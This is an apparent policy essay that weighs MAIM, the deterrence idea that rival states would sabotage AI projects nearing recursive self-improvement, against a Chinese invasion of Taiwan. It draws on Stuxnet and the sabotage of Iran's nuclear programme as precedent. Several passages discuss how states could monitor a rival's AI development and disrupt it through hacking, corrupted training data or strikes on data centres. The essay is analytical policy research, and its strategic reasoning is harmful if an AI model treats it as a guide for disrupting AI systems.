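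In the MIRI paper, Abecassis objects to making recursion the trigger for sabotage because a recursion might go too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. He thinks a state that waits for one is reacting as late as it possibly could. Hendrycks and Khoja take him to mean a recursion lasting days or weeks, and reply that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence.

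Both figures are forecasts, because nobody has watched a recursion run from start to finish. Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, not all of those months would be available for sabotage. A recursion would grow out of ordinary AI-assisted research, and Chinese officials might argue for some time about whether it had started. If the recursion took six months and the officials needed four to agree that it was happening, they would have two months left for sabotage.

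China could shorten the other steps by breaking into American systems early and deciding beforehand what evidence would be enough to act. But the hidden access could alarm Washington if American officials found it, and a decision made in advance would leave less room to correct a false alarm.

Hendrycks and Khoja also respond that inspections could support an earlier trigger if recursion turns out to be too late, but this leaves open whether an earlier trigger exists.

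### A stage that rivals can both detect and stop

For MAIM to work, AI development has to pass through some stage that a rival can recognise in time and then interrupt. Abecassis sets out seven conditions for deterrence in general. Three of them concern the red line:

- nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing it
- the other side can monitor it
- the other side can communicate it clearly.

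The rest require that the deterring state can carry out the threat, that the threat is believable, that the harm would outweigh the rival's gains, and that the rival responds to costs and benefits.

A red line at full recursion is close to what China fears but leaves very little time to act. An earlier line that catches dangerous models would also catch ordinary commercial ones, because a model trained to be good at programming will probably also be better at AI research. Developers often can't predict how good a model will be at a specific task, such as finding security flaws. A model can also improve a great deal after its main training run, through further training or through software that lets it use tools and work in steps. Foreign spies would have to judge a model's abilities with less information than its developers have.

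Barnett and Scher argue that if a dangerous ability required a training run with a huge amount of computing power, a rival could notice the run and disrupt it fairly easily, but the rival might get no warning if the ability required only a little extra training of an existing model.

Inspections could help, but Abecassis thinks the argument for getting them through threats is circular. In the 2025 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, a state uses the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. But without inspections, the state can't tell when its rival has crossed the line that would trigger sabotage, so it can't make a precise threat. It could instead threaten something easier to find, such as other AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. Abecassis calls this a kind of blackmail that states would have reason to resist.

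Hendrycks and Khoja expect talks to make the red line clearer over time, so they would say the threat doesn't need to be precise at the start. This avoids the circularity if the early threats are vague but still believable. But it also puts the most dangerous period first, when neither side knows exactly what the other will tolerate.

Abecassis also doubts that China could stop a project it had detected. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could resume from an earlier saved version. An attack on the chips would have to reach different kinds of hardware run by different operators before anyone switched off the power. He notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit.

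He has seen the same thing in tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments during an imagined AI crisis. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped AI development. He admits that this is a small sample, and the results depend partly on what the games' designers think sabotage can do.

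If sabotage only delays a project, MAIM may not deter a government that expects to dominate the world once the project is finished. But this objection matters less for the comparison with Taiwan, because a chip cutoff also only delays American AI. If 5% of the supply still came from elsewhere, a year's cutoff would set American compute back by about 11 months. It would set American AI back by less, since researchers would keep finding better algorithms. Repeated sabotage would match the cutoff if it delayed the leading project by something like half a year in every year. That is ambitious for hackers, but they wouldn't have to stop the project permanently.

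Abecassis would move the red line much further back, to the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Both are easier to monitor than a model's abilities, and he accepts that an earlier line would delay some benefits of advanced AI. He doesn't say what this would mean for Taiwan, but if the line were at chip production, Taiwan's fabs would become the main thing that China watched and threatened, whereas if it were at large data centres, most threats would be against sites in the United States and Taiwan would be better off.

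### Hardening

American companies could make sabotage harder, deliberately or by accident. Chinese hackers will probably have some way in for years, given how long Hendrycks expects full protection against a superpower to take. But sabotage could stop working long before American security was perfect. Barnett and Scher ask whether repeated sabotage is viable, since each attack shows the victim a weakness to fix, and the number of usable methods might fall to zero. Sabotage has to be repeated to match a chip cutoff. An attacker with ten unknown ways into American systems might delay a project ten times, but if the companies then fixed the weaknesses, China's remaining options would be missile strikes and cutting off Taiwan's chips.

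Renting compute from several cloud companies already gives developers some protection against sabotage, though they do it for commercial reasons. If China disabled one site, a developer with contracts elsewhere could move part of its work there.

American policy leans towards more security, but mostly for the government's own systems. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended new technical standards for high-security data centres serving the military and intelligence agencies. It also recommended that government agencies work with private developers on protection against hackers and insiders, but it did not order companies to harden the data centres where they train their models. Nor did it recommend that anyone stay vulnerable to China for the sake of stability, as MAIM's supporters would want.

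Barnett and Scher write that MAIM needs security strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing a dangerous model, but weak enough for rival governments to monitor the project and interfere with it. That range is narrow because a company that fixes a security flaw to keep criminals out usually keeps Chinese hackers out too. Companies can't easily leave their systems open to one foreign government, and few executives would want to justify doing so to their shareholders.

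Agreements about buildings would be easier to keep than agreements about software. Barnett and Scher suggest an international ban on putting data centres in bunkers or submarines. Inspectors and satellites could check most of the ban, which would preserve China's ability to strike data centres with missiles if nothing else worked. It would do little to preserve the option of milder sabotage, which would be the most useful kind for keeping China from attacking Taiwan.

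### When the pressure goes back to Taiwan

If a recursion would take a year or two and Chinese hackers could find and reach the project, sabotage would serve Beijing better than a war. It would take effect sooner and hit the work Beijing feared. American companies could keep using their other chips, so Washington would find the attack easier to tolerate.

If the same recursion took place behind good security, or in a project China had failed to identify, Beijing could not sabotage it, but cutting off Taiwan's chips would still have time to work. After a year without new chips, American companies would have about 63% less compute than they had expected. So measures that keep Chinese hackers from finding or entering AI projects would shift the pressure back towards Taiwan, even if they were only meant to protect a company's secrets.

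If the recursion were fast, invading Taiwan would not stop American superintelligence. Suppose the recursion took three months and China invaded on the day it began. By the end, American companies would have at most 22% less compute than without the invasion, and the project could easily make up the difference by taking chips from other users. Beijing would have to rely on the access its hackers already had, on missiles or on negotiation.

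China could also attack Taiwan before a fast recursion began. If a recursion needed ten times today's compute, American companies would reach that amount in a little over two years at their current pace, and a one-year cutoff of Taiwan's chips starting now would delay them by about 11 months. If it needed no more compute than they already had, a cutoff would not delay it at all. A government that feared a fast recursion would therefore have to attack early, based on a guess about how much compute a recursion needs. Chinese leaders don't seem to hold beliefs strong enough for that, and an attack would achieve less the longer they waited.

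Sabotage and a cutoff could also make each other more effective. Suppose China destroyed a tenth of America's AI chips. If supplies kept arriving from Taiwan as usual, American companies could replace the lost chips in about five weeks. If China had also cut off Taiwan's chips, and only 5% of the usual new supply still came from elsewhere, replacing them would take more than a year. A Chinese leadership that had already decided to invade for reasons unrelated to AI would therefore have much more to gain from attacking data centres as well. Cyberattacks that corrupt a model or its training data don't depend on the chip supply in this way, because they leave the chips intact, but a developer with a good saved copy could recover from them fairly quickly.

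## What sabotage did to the pressure for war over Iran's nuclear programme

No government is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's AI project to stop a bid for dominance, so the evidence on whether sabotage can replace war has to come from weapons programmes. MAIM's defenders point to Iran. The 2025 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that broke Iranian centrifuges. Hendrycks and Khoja, writing in September 2025, compare MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". Israel and the United States had bombed Iran three months earlier, so the defenders' main example includes both sabotage and war.

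### Israel's threat and the American alternative

Iran resumed enriching uranium at its Natanz plant in 2006. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most reactors use fuel with up to 5% uranium-235, while weapons need about 90%. Sanger (2012) reports in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* that Vice President Cheney urged President Bush to consider striking before Iran could make material for a bomb. The administration reviewed its military options several times and concluded that they would inflame a region already at war, with uncertain results.

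Israel was the more likely attacker. It had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and it bombed a Syrian one in 2007. American officials hoped that a cyberweapon would slow Iran and persuade Israel to hold off. Several told Sanger that Israel would have to believe the new method was working, and that the only way to convince it was to involve it in every part of the operation. There were also technical reasons to work with Israel, which had skilled hackers and good intelligence on Natanz.

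Obama continued the operation for a similar reason. He told aides that if it failed, there would be no time for sanctions and diplomacy, and Israel might attack and start a regional war. In *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (2022), the political scientists Nadiya Kostyuk and Erik Gartzke likewise call Stuxnet a substitute for Israeli air strikes. They also describe Nitro Zeus, an American plan to disable much of Iran's infrastructure by cyberattack, as an alternative to full-scale war.

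This is the most direct evidence for the substitution claim in the Iranian record. But it comes mainly from anonymous officials, some of whom had worked on the operation and had reason to remember it as having prevented a war. It also shows what Washington intended, not what Israel would have done. Israel had other reasons to wait, including American opposition and the difficulty of destroying underground plants with its own bombs.

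### How much time Stuxnet bought

Before Stuxnet, the CIA spent years slipping faulty parts and designs into Iran's supplies, with little effect. The worm was much more ambitious. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes how it worked, and a Red Cross teaching case, *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015), reprints parts of that account. The worm pushed centrifuges from their normal speed of 1,064 turns a second towards 1,410 for 15 minutes. About 27 days later it slowed them towards 2 turns a second for 50 minutes, and after another 27 days it began again. Meanwhile it sent the control room signals that everything was normal.

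Iranian engineers did not know why their centrifuges were failing. When a few failed, they shut down whole groups of 164 to look for sabotage, and the plant's managers fired some of their staff. International inspectors heard that Iran had stationed people inside the plant to report by radio what they saw, because nobody trusted the instruments.

Albright and his co-authors estimate that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Sanger's sources also put the loss at nearly 1,000, out of 5,000 then spinning, but they date it to the summer of 2010, after the worm had escaped onto the internet. If both accounts describe the same damage, one of them has the wrong date. A loss of 1,000 is about 11% of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges Iran had installed, and Abecassis uses that percentage to argue that sabotage achieves little.

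The delay is much harder to establish than the damage. Internal estimates by the Obama administration put it at 18 months to two years, and the security company Kaspersky Lab suggested five years or more. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, found the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she relied on the inspectors' data, which show performance at Natanz improving every year, including during the attacks. She concluded that the worm may have helped Iran, because Iran learned to protect its plants while the rest of the world relaxed.

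Jon Lindsay, who also studied the case, thinks Stuxnet at best slowed enrichment temporarily. The Cato Institute quotes him and reports that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

That growth doesn't rule out a delay. The stock grew by about 58% a year on average, so if Stuxnet set Iran back a year, it would otherwise have reached about 13,000 kilograms by 2013. An observer would have seen rapid growth in either case. Barzashka herself accepts that Iran's programme might have grown faster without the attacks.

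For the substitution claim, Israel's beliefs about the delay matter more than the delay itself. If Israeli leaders thought the worm had delayed Iran by two years, they could put off a strike for that long, even if Barzashka is right that it caused no delay. But such a false belief lasts only until the next inspection report. In September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations and demanded a red line on Iranian enrichment. So the pressure for a strike was strong again about two years after the attacks became public. Up to this point, sabotage seems to have postponed a war, if one was coming.

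### The 2015 agreement and what followed

Iran froze parts of its programme under an interim agreement in November 2013 and accepted tighter limits in 2015. Under the 2015 deal, it enriched uranium to no more than 3.67%, according to Reuters' *Iran's strongest card in nuclear talks* (2026). Under these agreements, Iran diluted its uranium enriched to up to 20%, or turned it into reactor fuel plates and shipped it abroad. Stuxnet had broken machines that Iran could replace, while the agreements also removed this material.

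Supporters of sabotage can claim some of the credit, since Obama wanted time for sanctions and diplomacy and got it. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) suggests another way sabotage might have helped. In the model, an attacker secretly damages a project so that the target doubts its own competence. Sanctions then work better, because the target is less willing to endure them for a project it no longer expects to succeed.

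For example, using invented numbers, suppose a government values a bomb at 100, loses 40 to sanctions if it continues, and thinks there is a 50% chance that its engineers can build one. It continues, because the expected value of 50 is more than the 40 it loses. Suppose also that engineers who can build a bomb have a bad year 20% of the time, and those who can't have one 80% of the time. After a bad year, the government's confidence in its engineers falls to 20%, so the expected value falls to 20 and it gives up.

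Now suppose the government is certain that an enemy is sabotaging it, and that sabotage makes even good engineers fail 80% of the time. It then learns nothing from a bad year, so its confidence stays at 50% and it continues. Vićić and colleagues find more generally that the effect of sabotage fades as the target comes to expect it. In the extreme case, the attacker gains nothing but has to keep attacking so that the target doesn't become even bolder.

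Iran had known about Stuxnet for years by the time it signed the nuclear deal. If the model is right, secret sabotage was adding little to the effect of the sanctions by then, and the sanctions probably mattered more. The model also poses a problem for MAIM, under which governments would announce their escalation ladders. An American developer that had heard China's threats would suspect China whenever a training run failed, and would be less likely to conclude that its own methods were bad.

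The agreement held for about three years. President Trump withdrew from it in 2018, and Iran quickly expanded its programme. This is the commitment problem again, but here the stronger state's promise failed. Iran had accepted limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief that a later American president could cancel.

Sabotage continued before the agreement and resumed after it. Attackers killed at least four people connected with the programme between 2010 and 2012. An explosion damaged a centrifuge workshop at Natanz in July 2020, and that November attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's earlier weapons work. Another explosion cut power to Natanz in April 2021. Most outside observers suspected Israel.

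Iran responded to the sabotage by enriching uranium further. After Fakhrizadeh's death, its parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20%, and within days of the April 2021 explosion the government announced that it would enrich to 60% for the first time. Iran may have wanted bargaining power in its talks with the new Biden administration anyway, so the explosion may not have been the main cause. The 60% uranium later became the main complaint against Iran, which makes this the stage at which sabotage most plausibly helped lead to war.

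### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined in. In 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy 2026, *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*). Both governments said Iran was getting too close to being able to make a nuclear weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, but it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

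In June 2025, covert action accompanied force rather than replacing it. As the bombing began, Israeli agents reportedly launched drones from inside Iran at air defences and missile launchers. Networks that could sabotage a nuclear plant in peacetime were also useful for opening a war.

Official estimates give no reason to think that the bombing delayed the programme much longer than the Stuxnet worm did. The Greek news article *Πού είναι τα αποθέματα ουρανίου του Ιράν και ποια η τύχη τους* (Μυράτ) reports that a Pentagon assessment of July 2025 said the strikes had set the programme back by up to two years. The Obama administration had claimed about the same for Stuxnet. Neither estimate deserves much trust, because both come from governments judging their own operations.

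The strikes did leave the attackers knowing less about Iran's programme. *Iran's nuclear stockpile* (Winkie, 2026) reports that Iran shut out the inspectors the following month. American intelligence concluded that the strikes had buried much of the highly enriched uranium at Isfahan without destroying it. The IAEA's head thinks that a little more than 200 kilograms of the uranium enriched to 60% is in tunnels there that the attacks left largely undamaged. With a working plant, Iran could enrich that uranium to weapons grade in days or weeks.

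A second war followed, which Reuters was calling a seven-month war by October 2026. The buried uranium had become one of the main obstacles to ending it. According to Winkie, military planners had reviewed options for seizing the uranium by force, which might have needed thousands of troops, and Trump threatened in May "to go in". In June, AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) described a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute the uranium and the United States would waive sanctions. In October, Vice President Vance was still demanding a "meaningful" cut in Iran's enrichment capacity as a condition of ending the war.

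Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Will Not Allow Enriched Nuclear Material to Leave the Country* (2026) reports that by November American officials were playing down the need for more strikes, while Iran's security chief said that not a particle of enriched material would leave the country and warned of consequences if the United States attacked again. After nearly two decades of sabotage and two bombing campaigns, the dispute was still about what Iran could enrich and who would hold the enriched material.

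Iran could not seriously threaten the American mainland, so it bombed Amazon's data centres in Gulf countries within its reach.

### Two readings of the same record

The best argument that sabotage can replace preventive war starts with how long war over Iran's programme was delayed. Stuxnet's first attacks came in 2008, and Israel did not bomb Iran's nuclear plants until 2025. In between, diplomats reached an agreement that limited enrichment more than any attack had. Hendrycks and Khoja ask only that MAIM gain some years. On this view, sabotage worked in Iran because it made time for the agreement, and the failure came when Washington abandoned it.

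How much sabotage helped prevent a strike depends on how likely one was without it. If the chance was 5% a year, there was a 42% chance of no strike in 17 years. If it was 20% a year, there was only about a 2% chance. Obama's reported worries suggest the annual chance was high around 2010, but it must have been much lower while the 2015 agreement was working. Sanctions and American pressure on Israel also made war less likely.

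On the opposite reading, sabotage only delayed the programme and made the underlying problem worse. Iran learned to protect its plants, raised its enrichment after each attack, and ended up with more dangerous material than it had at the start. Sabotage did not prevent the bombing, which began with covert operations.

Neither reading gives much support to the direct form of the added-trigger claim, that an act of sabotage starts a war. Iran retaliated on a limited scale. American prosecutors later charged Iranians with cyberattacks on American banks, and Iran is widely suspected of a 2012 attack that wiped thousands of computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. But Iran didn't go to war over Stuxnet or the killings, and the 2025 war began when Israel decided to attack.

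That record is too short to prove that sabotage is safe. At the 3% chance of war per incident assumed earlier, ten serious incidents would all pass without war about three times in four. Even at a 10% chance, all ten would pass without war 35% of the time. Iran was also much weaker than its attackers and had good reason to tolerate attacks.

### Iraq's reactor and China's bomb

Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 also came after sabotage. In April 1979 saboteurs, probably Israeli, blew up parts of the reactor in a French warehouse before France could ship them. The reactor arrived in Iraq anyway. Osirak is the clearest example of sabotage failing to replace an air strike, although the strike did not start a war. Iraq was already fighting Iran and was poorly placed to retaliate.

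Whether the raid sped up Iraq's effort is disputed. Before it, Iraq's most visible route to a bomb was a reactor that French technicians helped to operate and international inspectors could visit. Afterwards Saddam Hussein ordered a secret programme to enrich uranium. It grew to employ thousands of people, and its scale surprised inspectors when they uncovered it in 1991. That suggests the raid strengthened his determination.

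But the secret programme was slow, and Iraq had no nuclear weapon to deter the coalition that drove it out of Kuwait. The raid may have delayed an Iraqi bomb while making Saddam more determined to get one. Nobody can say how quickly the reactor would have led to a bomb, since inspections might have blocked that route. The raid clearly moved the programme out of sight, as the 2025 strikes did in Iran.

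The United States faced a similar choice over China in the early 1960s, when, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, it "seriously pondered" crippling the Chinese nuclear programme. Officials considered air strikes and sabotage by commandos from Taiwan. President Kennedy's government also sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action, without success. In September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers decided they would rather see China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. They expected to reconsider an attack if war with China broke out for some other reason. China tested its first bomb the next month.

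The feared shift in power happened, and there was no preventive war, with or without sabotage. Some American officials had already concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change much, given how many weapons the United States had. A government that expects to survive its rival's success has less need for preventive war or sabotage, which fits Fearon's doubts about how decisive AI would be. Hendrycks and colleagues also recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, which leaders did not carry out. Predictions of unbearable decline can be very persuasive at the time and still be wrong.

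But Johnson's advisers also saw a war that started for other reasons as an opportunity to attack China's nuclear programme. A Chinese government that had decided to invade Taiwan could likewise see the war as an opportunity to attack American data centres.

### Cyber operations and military force in general

Stuxnet alone can mislead, because it is famous for being unusual. *Fighting in Cyberspace* (Kostyuk and Gartzke 2024) argues that conflict in cyberspace generally neither triggers nor pre-empts conflict elsewhere. Its data on rival states from 2000 to 2010 suggest that governments generally use cyber and military operations independently, with Stuxnet one of a few exceptions.

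Kostyuk and Gartzke give two reasons in their earlier article on Ukraine. Hackers need a long time to find a usable weakness, so commanders struggle to coordinate them with troops. Cyber operations and armies also serve different aims. Cyber operations are good for stealing technology, gathering intelligence and influencing opinion, but a state that wants a neighbour's land still has to invade. They do find an indirect link, in which countries with more internet access fight more in cyberspace and less with armies, because information has become more valuable than territory.

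The implication for Taiwan depends on China's aim. Hacking is a natural choice for slowing American AI, which is close to an informational goal, but no cyber operation will give China control of the island. The data also end in 2010, the year Stuxnet became public and long before the AI race, so they are weak evidence of how states behave once such weapons are familiar.

Russia later tried, apparently for eight years, to use cyber operations against Ukraine in place of conventional force. In the weeks before the invasion of February 2022, hackers defaced 70 Ukrainian websites and disrupted the country's largest commercial bank, which restored its services within hours. Kostyuk and Gartzke conclude that the Kremlin saw a military campaign as its only option after failing to get what it wanted in cyberspace. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the same path from lost hope to war for states that can't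 disrupt their rivals. The case also suggests that weak sabotage offers little protection against war.

On the day Russia invaded Ukraine, an attack on the satellite company Viasat cut internet service in Ukraine and knocked thousands of German wind turbines offline. Officials who remember this could reasonably see a sudden attack on American computing as the start of a larger attack, particularly in a Taiwan crisis. But the Viasat attack seems to have had little military value. *Invisible Digital Front* (2017), an earlier study of Ukraine and Syria, found that cyberattacks did not noticeably change how either side fought.

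Lindsay's reading of Stuxnet is more encouraging for MAIM's defenders. He argues that cyber options are most attractive when deterrence is intact, which would favour their use between two nuclear powers that are afraid to fight. But he also finds that cyber attacks slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones, because complex attacks take a lot of skill and preparation. China would be using them against a country that is ahead in AI and at least its equal in cyberspace.

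### How far Iran resembles Taiwan

Stuxnet and Israel's bombs had the same target, Iran's nuclear programme. If Stuxnet broke enough centrifuges, Israel had less reason to bomb the rest, and Israel had no claim to Iranian land. China would be sabotaging data centres in the United States but invading Taiwan, which it claims as its territory. Perfect sabotage would remove China's AI motive for war but leave that claim in place. So even if sabotage did hold Israel back for 17 years, it would probably do less to prevent a war over Taiwan.

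The distribution of power was also different. Iran had no nuclear weapons and no way to sabotage American or Israeli ones, so the sabotage was one-sided enforcement by stronger states. The United States could answer Chinese sabotage far more forcefully than Iran answered Stuxnet. Iran's attacks in the Gulf in 2026 do suggest one similarity, that a state under attack may strike whatever its enemy values nearby. If China's data centres were under attack, that target would be Taiwan.

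Nuclear weapons already make a large war between the United States and China less likely, so sabotage could do less to reduce the risk. They also make a mistake more dangerous. Israel could bomb Osirak and Natanz without risking its own destruction, but neither Beijing nor Washington could be as confident of that if it struck the other's territory.

MAIM has some advantages over the sabotage of Iran's programme. Iran put two of its three known operating enrichment plants underground, but Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that developers could easily bury the largest data centres. Delaying AI may also be more useful than delaying Iran's programme was. Iran had decades to recover from losing a year or two, and the longer Israel waited, the more enriched uranium it had to fear. A delay to American AI would give TSMC time to expand in Arizona, which would weaken the AI motive for attacking Taiwan.

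Natanz was also unusually easy to monitor. Inspectors counted the centrifuges, weighed the uranium and had cameras in the plant. Scholars with access to those counts still disagree about whether Stuxnet set Iran back two years or not at all. China would have no inspectors inside American AI companies, and an AI project has nothing as countable as a centrifuge. China's leaders might call off an invasion because they wrongly believed their sabotage had worked, or order one because they wrongly believed it had failed.
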